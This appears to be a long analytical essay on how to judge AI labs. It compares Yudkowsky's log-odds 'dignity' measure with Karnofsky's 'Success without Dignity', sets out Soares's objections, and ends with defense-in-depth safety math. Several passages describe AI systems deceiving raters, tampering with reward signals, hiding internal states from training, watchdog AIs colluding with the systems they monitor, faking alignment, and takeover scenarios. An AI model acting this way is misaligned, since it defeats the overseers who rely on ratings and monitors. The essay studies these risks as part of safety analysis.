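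Coral concludes that people should sometimes give up on a project that can't be saved and put their effort elsewhere. In 2022 Yudkowsky drew the opposite practical lesson from the same curve, because people can't give up on Earth and switch to another planet. If their only project is at the bottom of the curve, they need a way to tell better work from worse when every option seems to leave the chance of success at 0%, and the log scale provides one.

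Small contributions can also matter a lot when the chance of survival is low, if others follow. Starting from 0.1%, ten doublings of the odds bring the chance to just over 50%. The first doubling adds a tenth of a percentage point and the last adds 17 percentage points, but the last would have achieved very little without the other nine. But someone who expects nine more doublings shouldn't estimate the chance at 0.1%, because an estimate made today ought to include whatever other people will probably do.

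### A contribution, or a passing grade?

Yudkowsky's definition of dignity sets no threshold for how much is enough. A project adds or removes bits compared with what would have happened without it. Dignity in this sense measures marginal contribution, so it is much closer to the success-without-dignity standard than to the adequacy standard. For example, a lab with weak security and a foolish board earns one bit if its research doubles humanity's odds of survival, whereas a scrupulous lab earns none if it has no effect on what anyone builds.

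When people call a lab's conduct undignified, they usually mean that no serious civilization would put up with it, which differs from Yudkowsky's definition. Karnofsky also uses the common meaning in his title, since he is asking whether humanity could survive after a poor effort. Under Yudkowsky's definition, "success without dignity" would mean that humanity survived although nobody had improved its odds.

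Yudkowsky sometimes uses "dignity" to describe how competent people are. In one of MIRI's conversations from late 2021, he discussed developers who might train an AI to accept correction in a simple setting, where any plot against the operators is easy to see, and then check its behavior in a harder setting kept out of the training. He thought it would be undignified to train on the harder setting too, which would ruin it as a check. The developers would show even less dignity if they saw bad behavior in the check and went ahead anyway, and less still if they had never thought to have a check.

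This ranking resembles the grades in the 2017 memo. It shows which developers are more careful, but Yudkowsky didn't estimate how much each practice would change the odds of survival. He expected even the most careful developers to end up with a system that passed the check and killed everyone later, so he may have thought the differences in odds were very small. When he calls one lab more dignified than another, he doesn't necessarily think it is much more likely to save anybody.

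Optimists and pessimists can use the log-odds measure together. Christiano disagreed with most of the post's factual claims and disliked most of its wording, but he liked this part. He supposed that Yudkowsky put the risk of doom at 99%, that he himself put it at 20%, and that researchers then made a breakthrough. Yudkowsky's figure might fall to 98% and Christiano's to 10%. Yudkowsky would then think the chance of survival had risen by one percentage point, while Christiano would think it had risen by ten. Measured in bits of log odds, their estimates of the improvement would be close, at 1.0 and 1.2.

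Christiano also described a simple model in which the agreement is exact. Suppose alignment succeeds if the quality of research exceeds some threshold T, and that quality is uncertain, following a logistic distribution with mean m and spread s. The chance of success is then 1/(1 + e^(−(m − T)/s)), and the log odds, in natural units, are (m − T)/s. Work that raises m by one unit adds 1/s to the log odds wherever the threshold is, so an optimist and a pessimist who disagree only about T will give the work the same score.

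Another commenter compared them to survivors of a plane crash at sea who know the shore lies to the west. They can agree on how far they have swum even if one thinks the beach is just over the horizon and another thinks it is a thousand miles away. But people who judge AI labs often disagree about whether a lab's work raises or lowers the odds of survival. Some believe a careful lab at the frontier adds bits through its safety research, while others believe it removes more by speeding up the race. Yudkowsky thought Christiano's research plans had no chance of working, so the two would have disagreed about how many bits those plans were worth. People can use the measure to state such disagreements more clearly, but not to settle them.

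This measure also makes excuses easier. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, Yudkowsky (2026) writes that AI researchers tell themselves they needn't quit because somebody else would take their place. He thinks they are right about being replaced, whether or not that excuses them. He says the same of whole companies. If a government ruined one, the others would buy the chips it no longer needed. A lab that closed would then earn very few bits, though it would no longer fail the adequacy standard by building something dangerous. But this argument also counts against founding a lab. If companies are that easy to replace, a new one improves the odds only by doing something its replacement would not have done, and its founders should be able to say what that is.

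### When the pessimist might be wrong

The measure goes wrong if people apply it carelessly to their own uncertainty. Suppose a pessimist gives 90% probability to a bleak world, where the chance of survival is 0.1%, and 10% to a hopeful world, where it is 30%. Her overall estimate of the chance of survival is 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 30%, or about 3.1%. She can support one of two projects. The first doubles the odds of survival if the world is bleak and does nothing otherwise. The second doubles the odds only if the world is hopeful, raising the chance there from 30% to 46%.

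| Project | Average bits over both worlds | Rise in overall chance | Rise in log odds of the overall chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helps only in the bleak world | 0.9 | 0.09 points | 0.04 bits |
| Helps only in the hopeful world | 0.1 | 1.6 points | 0.63 bits |

The first project looks nine times as good if she averages the bits, but the second is about 18 times as good if she cares about survival. The two rankings must agree if she works out the overall chance of survival first and then takes its log odds, because log odds always rise with probability.

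Averaging bits can even reward ignorance, which would be strange for an idea that was supposed to protect people from self-deception. One commenter on the post considered a coin flip that decides whether the chance of survival is 0.1% or 1%. The overall chance before the flip is 0.55%, which is better than a fixed 0.5%, but the average of the two log odds is worse. Someone who maximized average log odds would also prefer not to see how the coin landed, because she has −7.5 bits before looking and either −10 or −6.6 after, which averages −8.3.

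Yudkowsky replied by comparing humanity to a gambler. A gambler who expects many more rounds shouldn't stake everything on a bet with a 51% chance of doubling her money and a 49% chance of ruin. She should risk a fraction each time so that her gains can compound. He thought the same was true of humanity while its chances were low and it had more opportunities ahead. In his view, the long-run goal is to raise the probability of survival itself, and dignity is a short-run target while that probability is still very low. His reply explains why log odds are useful for choosing one project after another. It doesn't justify averaging log odds over different theories about how hard alignment is, and he didn't claim that it did.

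In the example, 97% of the pessimist's overall chance of survival comes from the hopeful world, although she thinks that world is unlikely. She therefore has a strong reason to care about how labs would behave there. If alignment turns out to be only moderately hard, ordinary good practice at an imperfect lab might decide the outcome, so she should want labs to adopt it even though she expects it to be futile.

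### Planning on convenient assumptions

That conclusion sounds close to something Yudkowsky warns against. In MIRI's drone dialogue, Amber says she could assume Coral is wrong about everything, since she can't win if Coral is right. She admits to reasoning like this whenever victory starts to look unlikely. Coral answers that a person might get away with it once in a lifetime. If Amber makes five such assumptions, each with an independent one in five chance of being true, she is planning for a world with a probability of about 0.03%.

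The 2022 post adds that people who reason this way don't usually keep count of their assumptions. Each time they meet an unpleasant fact, they assume it away because otherwise they would be doomed. They also overestimate their own schemes. Yudkowsky expected alignment to resemble rocketry or computer security, where surprises mostly make things harder. In such a field, he wrote, a plan that at first seems to have a 40% chance of working has none, and one that seems certain to work, even to him, might have a 50% chance. Desperate schemes can also do harm, because people who think they are doomed anyway stop listening to objections.

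The pessimist in the example does none of this. She gives the hopeful world a 10% probability, acts on that, and still tells people that the overall chance of survival is 3.1%. She would be deceiving herself if she said the chance was 30%, or if she ignored the harm when supporting a project that would be useful in the hopeful world but disastrous in the bleak one.

Jeffrey Ladish (2022) made a similar distinction in *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs*. In the card game Magic: The Gathering, a player who is losing works out which cards could still save the game, called outs, and plays as if one of them will be drawn. Ladish thought this was Yudkowsky's strategy under a less depressing name. He distinguished assumptions that are merely comfortable from things that have to go right for humanity to survive. If a successful plan needs several such things, it is reasonable to work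 on one even while the others look unlikely.

Commenters replied that a Magic player knows what cards are in the deck. Nobody knows all the ways we could survive AI, so a person who stakes everything on the one way she can see may ruin others she hasn't noticed. A lab could easily make this mistake if its leaders decided that the only hope was for them to build AGI first, and then ignored the damage that racing does to every other hope.

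Yudkowsky's rule against convenient assumptions doesn't follow from the log-odds measure. The rule is advice about belief, and anyone who weighs chances needs honest estimates, whether they count in bits or in percentage points. People who ignore the rule will get wrong answers from the measure.

### Lying and breaking rules

Yudkowsky also rejects the idea that people should lie about how bad things are so that the public stays calm and supporters keep giving money. If good people lied, he argues, nobody could rely on what they said, and they couldn't coordinate with others or among themselves. If some real hope appeared, they would need the trust of the people they had deceived.

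He compares the question to robbing a bank to help the poor. Some people who think about consequences will notice without being told that robbers get caught, banks become costlier to run, and people trust each other less. Others count only the money that reaches the poor. He tells the second group to stop calculating and go by their ordinary sense of right and wrong.

Yudkowsky wrote *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* after somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house. He argues that if Hassabis tried to shut down DeepMind, Google would replace him, and that the same goes for any other executive or researcher. Shutting down 5% of AI research wouldn't save 5% of humanity, he says, because everyone would still die, only slightly later. In his view, only a worldwide ban enforced by governments could work. Of violence by individuals he writes, "Even if you throw away all your morals,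 that doesn't make it work," and he argues that it just loses the cause public sympathy.

The log-odds measure by itself does not rule out lies or violence. If a lie really doubled humanity's odds, it would earn one bit, the same as honest research with that effect. To forbid it, Yudkowsky has to add the empirical claim that lies and crimes of this kind backfire. The claim is plausible, and the case for it is very strong for violence against individual executives, since other people would take over their work. The case is weaker for a small lie that a lab is unlikely to be caught telling.

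He also argues in the 2022 post that his ethics "aren't for sale at the price point of failure", and asks why anyone would break their principles when the world isn't going to be saved anyway. This fits awkwardly with the rest of the post. He treats a move from 0.1% to 0.2% as a real achievement when he encourages people to keep working, but as too small to justify lying when he tells them not to lie. Both can be good advice, but the advice against lying judges the gain in percentage points, so it can't come from a scale on which every doubling counts the same.

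The argument that a lie gains too little to be worth telling also weakens as the chances of survival improve. A lie that doubled the odds would add about a tenth of a percentage point if the chance of survival were 0.1%, but 17 points if it were 50%. Someone as hopeful as Karnofsky therefore can't rely on this argument, and neither can a lab whose leaders think that humanity has a fair chance and that their own success would improve it. Such a lab will stay honest only if its leaders believe that lies backfire, or if they treat honesty as a rule they won't break for any gain in the odds of survival.

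## The case that a disorderly path could succeed

Holden Karnofsky, who wrote the hopeful reply to Yudkowsky, co-founded the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. When he wrote the reply, he was already married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and co-founder. He joined Anthropic himself almost two years later, in 2025, and has worked on its Responsible Scaling Policy. These ties don't make his arguments wrong, but they matter to anyone using those arguments to judge Anthropic, because the arguments rest partly on his own rough guesses.

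Karnofsky had already written two stories in which humanity avoids catastrophe because a leading lab and a monitoring organization make many good choices. In "Success without Dignity," he asks whether humanity could get by with minimal dignity, meaning almost no growth in the field after March 2023 and no very surprising discoveries. He claims only that the chance of avoiding takeover would still be above 10%. That is consistent with an 89% chance of takeover, and it leaves out every other way that AI could go badly.

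Yudkowsky doesn't set a high standard either. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), his list of reasons to expect disaster, he writes that he would accept an AGI that carried out one pivotal engineering task with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. He and Karnofsky disagree about how likely humanity is to meet even a low standard with imperfect methods.

### How the first powerful systems might turn out safe

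Karnofsky divides the problem into two parts. Developers first have to build safe AI systems that are roughly as capable as people. Then somebody has to prevent a takeover by more dangerous systems, which may come later or from more careless developers.

Karnofsky assumes that developers will train AI in two stages. In pretraining, a system learns to predict a huge amount of human writing and other data. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks, people rate the attempts, and the training process makes highly rated behavior more common. He thinks this will probably produce a dangerous system unless developers take precautions, but he doesn't think this is inevitable. He names four factors that could determine whether it happens.

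One factor is how accurate the ratings are. If a system can get a better rating by fooling the people who judge it, training will teach it to fool them. Labs might work hard to prevent this for reasons unrelated to takeover. They could break tasks into parts that people can check, or have AI systems supervise each other.

The outcome also depends on which lesson a system most naturally draws from its training. A system that has absorbed enough human writing probably has concepts of both doing what its supervisor hopes for and tricking the supervisor into thinking it did well. Either can earn good ratings, but even basic audits might make trickery hard enough that training favors the honest approach. A commenter who had published a paper on this question replied that a capable system might try both, because even if it thought the supervisor's wishes were probably what counted, it could easily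 test whether tampering with the reward signal worked too.

Developers can also choose between supervising each step a system takes and rating only the final result of a long task. Rating only results leaves much more room for deception along the way. In 2023 Karnofsky was somewhat reassured that the most capable models had received little training on long tasks. He guessed that the situation would get worse, and labs have since made reinforcement learning a much larger part of training.

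Finally, Karnofsky leaves open whether a capable system naturally forms ambitious goals. He says only that modern methods are not clearly set up to produce systems that pursue a goal as far as they can. This is the weakest part of his case, because training could produce an ambitious system even if nobody set out to build one.

Karnofsky then suggests countermeasures that wouldn't need a scientific breakthrough. Developers could train AI "watchdogs" to argue that other systems are dangerous, and have people examine a random sample of the arguments in depth so that the watchdogs learn to make correct ones. They could also attack their own systems and train away whatever bad behavior they find. With luck, they might even find a way to train a system on its own internal states, so that it learns to avoid those associated with dishonesty.

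Karnofsky admits that training on internal states might just teach a system to disguise them, and he hopes this will be too hard for a system of roughly human ability. Attacking one's own systems has a similar weakness. If bad behavior becomes rarer after training, a developer can't easily tell whether the system has stopped misbehaving or has become harder to catch. Karnofsky has illustrated this elsewhere with Lance Armstrong, who seemed unusually clean during cycling's crackdown on doping because he was unusually good at hiding his own.

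AI watchdogs might also side with the systems they monitor, as Yudkowsky expects. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) replies that realistic schemes for using AI systems to check each other don't depend on what those systems want. Developers can keep searching for a system that raises compelling objections to another system's proposals, and training will select for that ability.

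### Learning from smaller failures

Christiano thinks Yudkowsky often blurs two claims. Christiano agrees with the first, that humanity has to get alignment right on the first critical try, meaning the first time a system is able to take over. He rejects the second, that researchers can't learn anything about alignment from failures before that point. Researchers can reproduce alignment failures on a small scale and study them, and they can set themselves standards they can't yet meet for understanding a model's internals.

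Yudkowsky would reply that the worst problems stay hidden, because a sufficiently capable system will deliberately look aligned. Christiano thinks researchers can study that tendency in advance too. If they can't solve it, they lose regardless of what other problems it hides, but solving it would make those problems visible so they could work on them. He also expects AI systems to greatly speed up alignment research before they become catastrophically dangerous.

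Christiano's post is only partly encouraging. He thinks companies will probably be able to build valuable products without solving alignment, so he doesn't expect them to be forced to solve it until it is too late. In 2019 he gave even odds that humanity would rise to a new challenge with very large stakes, but the response to COVID made him less confident. He thinks the lack of early pressure to solve alignment makes the institutional problem vastly harder but affects the scientific problem much less. He says it is still mostly unknown how hard the scientific problem is.

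How a lab responds to small failures matters a lot in judging it. A lab learns from a failure only if it investigates the cause. It can instead patch the symptom and release the product on schedule, and customers may not notice the difference. Christiano's optimism about trial and error therefore depends on labs responding well to their errors, which research methods can't guarantee.

### After the first safe systems

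If a developer built safe AI of roughly human ability, the world would have far more labor for alignment research, for finding evidence of danger, and for enforcing rules on AI development, but also for building more powerful and dangerous systems. Karnofsky argues that safety research wouldn't have to keep pace with the development of such systems indefinitely, because one big success might be enough.

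He describes three possibilities. AI researchers might find a cheap method of alignment that keeps working as systems become more capable, and nearly every developer might adopt it. Researchers might demonstrate the danger so convincingly that governments set up a strict regime of standards and monitoring, perhaps led by a coalition that was already ahead in AI. Or AI might become so good at finding and fixing security holes that developers could contain even extremely capable systems.

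Any of these could make misaligned systems rare compared with aligned ones. People and their aligned systems could then use their greater numbers to keep misaligned systems rare, for instance by pushing for better monitoring.

In this picture, no lab has to perform what Yudkowsky calls a pivotal act, a decisive step to stop anyone else from building a system that destroys the world. Christiano considers the search for such acts misguided. Aligned systems could lower the risk gradually by improving research, providing evidence of danger, and taking opportunities that an unaligned system might otherwise use to grow explosively. He adds that a lab powerful enough to impose a policy on the whole world could impose anything else too, and that governments would rightly see it as a threat to their existence. On this view, a lab shouldn't excuse its conduct by saying that it needs to be first in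 order to save everyone.

Karnofsky's optimism depends on some time passing between human-level AI systems and far more capable ones. He cites an analysis by Tom Davidson that implies a gap of perhaps only months, though he thinks AI workers could do a lot in that time. Their job would be easier if AI research mainly increased the number of systems instead of making each one more capable. In a footnote, Karnofsky says that the second, more dangerous outcome seems more likely to him. He still gives less than even odds that AI systems will become too capable for their supervisors before anyone has safe ones to help.

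Greater numbers also won't protect anyone if attacking is much easier than defending. Byrnes has argued that a few misaligned systems might find ways to cause destruction that only drastic measures could prevent. Karnofsky answers that capable people who want to cause mass destruction turn up occasionally, but have done little damage without a large following or control of a government. He adds that misaligned systems would be less likely to attack if they expected to lose. However, his evidence is about humans, so it applies less to an attacker that can do the work of a whole research institute.

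### Soares's objection

Nate Soares doubts that developers can get as far as building a safe AI researcher. *Discussion with Nate Soares on a key alignment difficulty*, which Karnofsky wrote and Soares reviewed, examines a training method that Karnofsky chose because it seemed unusually safe. Developers build a language model about 1,000 times larger than GPT-3 and assume that pretraining has made it capable of important alignment research. They then use about ten episodes of reinforcement learning to train it to act exactly as a particular researcher, Alice, would. A perfect imitation of Alice would be safe, since she doesn't do anything horrific.

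Soares thinks the model would probably be dangerous anyway. To predict what Alice does at the edge of human knowledge, it has to learn how she steps back from a problem, reconsiders what she is trying to achieve, and removes obstacles. These habits are useful for almost any goal, and people display them constantly, so the model has plenty of examples. Alice's decency is harder to learn because much of her behavior would fit other motives. Even if she secretly wanted to turn the world into paperclips, she wouldn't murder random people for their money, since that would be a bad way to do it.

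Doing original research then takes the model into situations unlike any in its training. It can correct slightly wrong habits of pursuing goals by noticing that it isn't gaining options or power, but nothing similar will correct a slightly wrong version of decency. A model without the goal-directed habits would be safe, but Soares expects it to explore the problem aimlessly and do no useful research.

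Karnofsky replies that avoiding obviously terrible actions may be much easier to learn than the full range of human values, and that a system might do excellent alignment research while being "dumb in many ways" and rarely reflecting on its own goals. A later reviewer pointed out that both replies rely on the imitation being imperfect. The model has to imitate well enough to be useful but not so well that it acquires the dangerous habits, and nobody has shown that such a level exists. The reviewer also doubted that a small amount of reinforcement learning would be enough.

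Soares was about 85% confident in his argument. He said this confidence comes from an imaginary game he plays against himself, in which one side proposes ways for the AI to go wrong and the other names training data that would have prevented them. He suspected that Karnofsky would find this answer frustrating, and it is, because nobody else can check who won. Karnofsky didn't defer to him, but said he could imagine becoming about 70% confident in Soares's view if he thought about it for much longer.

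Even so, the two men made their disagreement unusually easy to test. If the method had at least a 20% chance of producing safe and powerful AI, Karnofsky would think developers might get lucky. If the chance were 10% or less, he would think they needed large advances in research or a better way to train AI.

Karnofsky and Soares also discussed what evidence should change their minds. Karnofsky thought Soares should reconsider if AI systems became the main contributors to serious alignment papers without disaster, while still being silly in many ways and trained roughly as they were in 2023. Karnofsky would reconsider if AI systems often led research as interesting as an average paper in *Science* or *Nature* but never did alignment work of that quality. Soares considers much human alignment research hopeless, so he worried that they wouldn't agree on which papers were serious. Both could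 then feel vindicated by the same papers.

### Multiplying the objections

Karnofsky discusses three common reasons to think his hopes are unrealistic. AI might become much more capable than its supervisors too quickly. Human-level ability might come with ambitious, misaligned aims, as Soares argues. A few misaligned systems might be able to defeat many aligned ones. He considers each objection plausible but less than 50% likely.

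That is less comforting than it sounds, because any one of these problems could be enough to cause takeover. If each of the three objections independently has a 40% chance of being right, the chance that all of them are wrong is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 22%.

| Chance that each objection is right | Chance that all three are wrong, if independent |
|---|---|
| 20% each | 51% |
| 30% each | 34% |
| 40% each | 22% |
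| 50% each | 13% |
| 70% for ambitious aims, 40% for each of the others | 11% |
| 85% for ambitious aims, 40% for each of the others | 5% |

Karnofsky's claim can still hold after this calculation because he only says that the chance of avoiding takeover is above 10%. At 22%, the rest of his story would need to work a little under half the time to reach 10%, and at 13%, about 80% of the time. Humanity might also survive if one of the objections is right, which would raise the odds a little. But someone who shares Soares's 85% confidence on just one objection will have trouble reaching 10%.

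The objections probably aren't independent. For example, alignment might be equally likely to be hard or easy, with each objection having a 70% chance of being right if it is hard and a 10% chance if it is easy. Each objection would still have a 40% chance overall, but the chance that all three are wrong would rise from 22% to 38%. If they were always right or wrong together, it would be 60%. The chance could also fall below 22%, possibly to zero, if each objection tended to be right when the others were wrong. A positive correlation seems more likely, since someone who expects capable systems to be naturally ambitious has some reason to expect the other problems too.

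Karnofsky doesn't specify whether "less than 50%" is a conditional probability, which also matters. Whether many aligned systems could hold off a few misaligned ones is only a question if developers have already managed to build the aligned ones. A reader should therefore estimate the chance of that objection on the assumption that the earlier two are wrong. If all the figures are conditional in this way, multiplying them gives the exact answer without assuming independence.

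Soares used this kind of reasoning when he said that his high confidence in doom comes from its "being disjunctive", meaning that there are many separate ways to fail. But Christiano points out that hopes can be disjunctive too. If each of Karnofsky's three possible successes with human-level AI had an independent 20% chance, the chance of at least one would be 49%. The estimate can change a lot depending on whether someone lists ways to fail or ways to succeed, so it is only as reliable as the list. Even so, multiplication shows that a person can consider every objection unlikely and still have good reason to be afraid.

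### Who has to prove what

Karnofsky thinks the burden of proof is on people who are nearly certain of doom. He argues that AI takeover is a fairly specific event, and that assuming minimal dignity doesn't narrow down the future very much. This is reasonable for a claim as modest as his. But how specific an event seems depends on how one describes it. Humans in every country permanently controlling machines far more capable than themselves also sounds like a specific event.

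One commenter on the essay agreed with Karnofsky about who bears the burden of proof but thought it was easy to meet. The commenter argued that people who introduce revolutionary technologies have almost never shown much foresight about the long-term effects. Social media companies made few efforts to prevent harm to society, and the food industry did little better on obesity. In this view, humanity has never really controlled technological progress, so a good future would require a radical improvement and not just the absence of a catastrophe. These examples are good evidence that AI will cause serious problems but weaker evidence that it will take over, since none of those technologies permanently took control away from humans.

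Lukas Gloor gives an example closer to AI in *We might be missing some key feature of AI takeoff* (2024). Early discussions of AI risk considered whether a superhuman system could escape onto the internet. As far as he knows, nobody pointed out that companies might connect increasingly helpful systems to the internet themselves, for profit. Safety groups might design tests for dangerous abilities, but it would still be hard to make a lab slow down when its model failed one. If even people who had worried about AI for years didn't foresee companies putting it online, a lab shouldn't assume it will recognize the crucial moment when it comes.

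Karnofsky's argument has a bigger problem when it is used to judge labs. He is discussing what people should believe, but the burden of proof can be different when somebody wants permission to do something dangerous. A drug company has to show that a new drug is safe even though most new drugs wouldn't kill many people. A lab therefore can't point to weak arguments for doom instead of giving evidence that its own system is safe.

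### Dumpster fires and bednets

Karnofsky observes that most successful human ventures look like "dumpster fires" from up close. He includes organizations he helped build, and mentions a few successes against global threats, such as the eradication of smallpox. He expects society to handle AI risk the same way, with fallible alignment methods and rules that companies can game. But he doesn't think this makes catastrophe certain, just as a person sleeping under a bednet with gaping holes may still not get malaria.

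This is a good reply to the claim that a messy effort must fail, but it isn't evidence that the effort will succeed, because failures look messy too. Suppose that 95% of successful ventures and 98% of failed ones look messy from up close. Learning that a venture is messy would then barely change its odds of success, multiplying them by 0.95/0.98, or about 0.97.

The bednet also has to stop only mosquitoes, which don't plan a way through it. Holes would matter more if a capable AI system were searching for them. *Won't the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent*, on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book, is much more pessimistic about the industry's carelessness. It argues that even if modern methods could produce a safe superintelligence, companies at today's level of competence would almost certainly fail to build one.

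Karnofsky's practical advice follows from his belief that the outcome is still open. People who think that only a miracle can save humanity tend to value more time and brilliant researchers with unexpected ideas. He thinks many ordinary contributions could also help, including better security and monitoring, clear communication, and a good reputation with regulators and the public. He suspects that some people prefer the pessimistic view because they enjoy intellectual work and dislike public relations. One could similarly suspect that some people prefer his view because they would like to work at a well-funded AI company.

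He values honest and careful discussion highly, but he reluctantly concedes that harming it does not always rule out a plan. In a footnote, he gives the example of working for an AI lab and speeding up AI, which might make the situation worse and still be right. He says he plans to write more about this, so the essay does not settle when such work is right, the question that matters most for judging labs.

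### What this implies for a lab

If many small improvements can change the outcome, it makes sense to judge a lab by its effect on the odds of success. A chaotic release counts against the lab but is not enough by itself to condemn it, while useful research and support for good laws count in its favor.

Whether a lab passes depends on what it is compared with. Most labs could pass if compared with their most reckless rival. But Karnofsky's reasoning also applies to improvements that a lab could have made and didn't. If every little bit helps, a lab that refuses a cheap security measure gives up a little safety, whatever its rivals are doing. An assessor should therefore also compare the lab with what it could realistically have done. This makes the success-without-dignity standard considerably more demanding than only requiring a lab to be better than its rivals.

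The main danger of judging a lab by its net effect is that the lab can defend almost anything as helpful on balance. Suppose a lab's safety research adds 0.3 bits to humanity's log odds of survival, and its effect on the race removes 0.2. Starting from an even chance, the lab raises the probability of survival to about 51.7%. If its effect on the race removes 0.4 bits instead, the probability falls to about 48.3%. Nobody can measure either effect precisely enough to tell these cases apart, and the people making the estimate often work for the lab or own shares in it.

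Karnofsky shows how this can go wrong in a fictional account of an AI catastrophe. A worried employee asks the company to wait until it can show that the risk is low. A colleague answers that a less cautious company would just go ahead. The employee suggests lobbying for regulation, and the colleague replies that other countries would catch up. The colleague also objects that using servers with no internet connection, or spending more on speculative safety research, would take too much time. Any of these answers might be correct. But the company does nothing that would slow it down, and its reasoning would lead to the same result however dangerous its systems were.

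A lab can avoid this by saying in advance how it expects a decision to help and what would show that it was wrong. If it says it must build a frontier model to do important safety research, it should name the questions it can't answer with weaker models. A year later, outsiders could check whether it had answered them and whether other developers had used the answers. A lab that promises to slow down when a model becomes too dangerous should say which test results would count and how long it would wait.

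Industry-wide forecasts can help too. In a debate with a more pessimistic researcher, Christiano predicted that alignment would receive 5% to 50% of total investment, depending on how severe the risk appeared, while his opponent expected 1% to 5%. Christiano also predicted delays of three to six months if the risks looked significant but somewhat subtle. A lab could publish its own alignment spending share and delays so that people could see which forecast its conduct supports.

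Such tests can't show directly whether a lab has improved humanity's chances. *Playing in the dark* compares AI safety to the American war in Vietnam, where analysts called the Whiz Kids tracked casualties, air missions and kill ratios. Their figures improved while the United States lost the war. Karnofsky thinks that humanity could survive even if its safety efforts went as badly as possible, or be doomed even if they went well, so the final outcome wouldn't show how well a lab had behaved. Failed predictions are more informative. If a lab said it needed to be at the frontier to influence other developers, but none had copied its safety practices after several years, it would have to find a better justification or change what it was doing.

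## Whether partial safety measures add up

A lab that fixes its security but keeps a careless board has met one of Yudkowsky's six requirements and failed another. How much the fix helps depends on how safety measures combine. If survival requires every measure to work, strengthening one doesn't help much while others remain weak. If any single measure can stop a catastrophe, several mediocre ones may be enough. The adequacy standard fits the first case, since a project has to meet every requirement. Karnofsky's hope that a "dumpster fire" of an effort could still succeed fits the second better.

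### One set of numbers, two answers

Suppose a good outcome needs six things, each with an independent 50% chance. The chance of getting all six is 0.5^6, or about 1.6%. A lab that makes one of them certain raises the chance only to about 3.1%.

Now suppose that an AI system tries to do something catastrophic, and that five independent barriers each have a 50% chance of stopping it. The probability that all five fail is 0.5^5, which is also 3.1%, so humanity survives 96.9% of the time. The measures are no better than before, but now only one has to work.

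| Links perfected, or barriers in place | Chain of six: chance of survival | Barriers: chance of survival |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.6% | 0% |
| 1 | 3.1% | 50% |
| 2 | 6.3% | 75% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 87.5% |
| 4 | 25% | 93.8% |
| 5 | 50% | 96.9% |
| 6 | 100% | 98.4% |

Perfecting the first link in the chain adds 1.6 percentage points and perfecting the last adds 50, whereas the first barrier adds 50 points and the sixth adds 1.6. Partial measures add up in both cases, but in a chain most of the benefit comes from perfecting the last few links. So someone who thinks safety works like a chain can value a lab's improvement and still think the lab is far from safe.

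Michael Kremer gave the chain its standard mathematical form in his 1993 paper *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*. The title refers to the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. In his model, a product requires n tasks, worker i does a task with quality q_i between 0 and 1, and expected output is proportional to q_1 × q_2 × … × q_n. Two mediocre workers can't replace one good one. The gain from raising one worker's quality is proportional to the product of everyone else's, so a careful worker adds the most when the others are careful too.

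This affects where safety-minded researchers should work. Suppose two labs each have two critical tasks and succeed only if both are done well. Of the four available researchers, two have a 90% chance of doing a task well and two have a 50% chance. If the two better researchers work together, their lab has an 81% chance of success and the other has 25%. If they split up, each lab has a 45% chance. The chance that at least one lab succeeds is 86% if they work together and 70% if they split up, so gathering the careful people in one lab helps if the world needs only one success. But the chance that both labs succeed is about 20% either way, so it doesn't help if the world needs every lab to avoid disaster.

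In *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* (2022), Soares argued that AI risk resembles a chain, where one broken link is enough for failure, and put the chance of ruin above 90%. He argued that there has to be some way to use an early AGI to keep others from destroying the world, and that a leading organization has to accept that plan and have time to carry it out. Researchers have to notice every lethal problem early enough to solve it. The organization also has to tell real alignment solutions from fake ones under great pressure, and keep its technology from leaking.

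He concedes that this is not a strict chain, because a good enough technical solution might make up for a badly run team. A commenter also noticed that the chain leaves out whether a rogue AI would be able to defeat humanity. If the chain gives a 1.6% chance of survival, but half of all takeover attempts would fail anyway, the chance of survival is about 51%.

Bensinger replied that he expects an early AGI to win because human reasoning is so poor. His example was AlphaGo Zero, which surpassed 2,500 years of human thought on Go after about 72 hours of playing against itself. This shows that human experts can be far from the best possible performance. But Go has fixed rules, and a program can practice it millions of times without anyone trying to stop it, so the example is weaker evidence about a fight for control of the world.

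### When the barriers share a weakness

All these calculations assume that the measures succeed or fail independently. Suppose instead that in some share of cases a single common cause makes all the measures work or all of them fail, with even odds. In the remaining cases they are still independent.

| Share of cases that a common cause decides | Six links, all needed | Five barriers, one needed |
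|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.6% | 96.9% |
| 10% | 6.4% | 92.2% |
| 25% | 13.7% | 85.2% |
| 50% | 25.8% | 73.4% |
| 100% | 50% | 50% |

Common causes make a chain, where every condition must hold, more likely to succeed, but they make a set of barriers, where only one must hold, more likely to fail. If the correlation is perfect, the two models give the same answer, because measures that always fail together amount to a single measure. Soares accepts that his conditions are correlated, mainly through humanity's general competence. Listing more problems therefore can't lower his estimate of survival below the chance that he is wrong about that competence, though he thinks that chance is small.

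AI companies now often describe their safety work as a set of barriers. Google DeepMind and OpenAI both appeal to "defense in depth," the engineering practice of stacking protections so that if one fails, others still work. Dung and Mai (2025) examined how much this reduces risk in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*. Ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time will all fail at once in one of ten billion cases if their failures are independent, but in 10% of cases if they always fail together.

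They then compared seven alignment techniques with seven conditions that might make them fail, such as AI systems learning early to fake good behavior, or behaving well in training and dangerously elsewhere. Training on human ratings, training on AI ratings, and using a weaker system to supervise a stronger one are all easy to add to today's models, but they share nearly all their weaknesses. Six of the seven techniques could fail if good behavior in training didn't carry over to new situations.

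Some combinations look much better, such as having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge while researchers also find and alter a model's internal representations of concepts like honesty. In Dung and Mai's assessment, the only weakness these two techniques clearly share is the risk that training won't carry over. But they know of no highly capable general system trained through debate, and they call their analysis exploratory. They also left out monitoring and other controls outside training, which might fail for different reasons.

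They conclude that researchers should often prefer an unreliable technique with unusual weaknesses to a reliable one with common weaknesses. For example, if a lab's main safeguard fails 10% of the time, a second that fails in exactly the same cases adds nothing, while an independent safeguard that fails 40% of the time cuts the risk from 10% to 4%. The techniques with the most unusual weaknesses also tend to be the most expensive or reduce performance the most, so a lab in a race has a reason to combine techniques that are cheaper or reduce performance less but share the same weaknesses.

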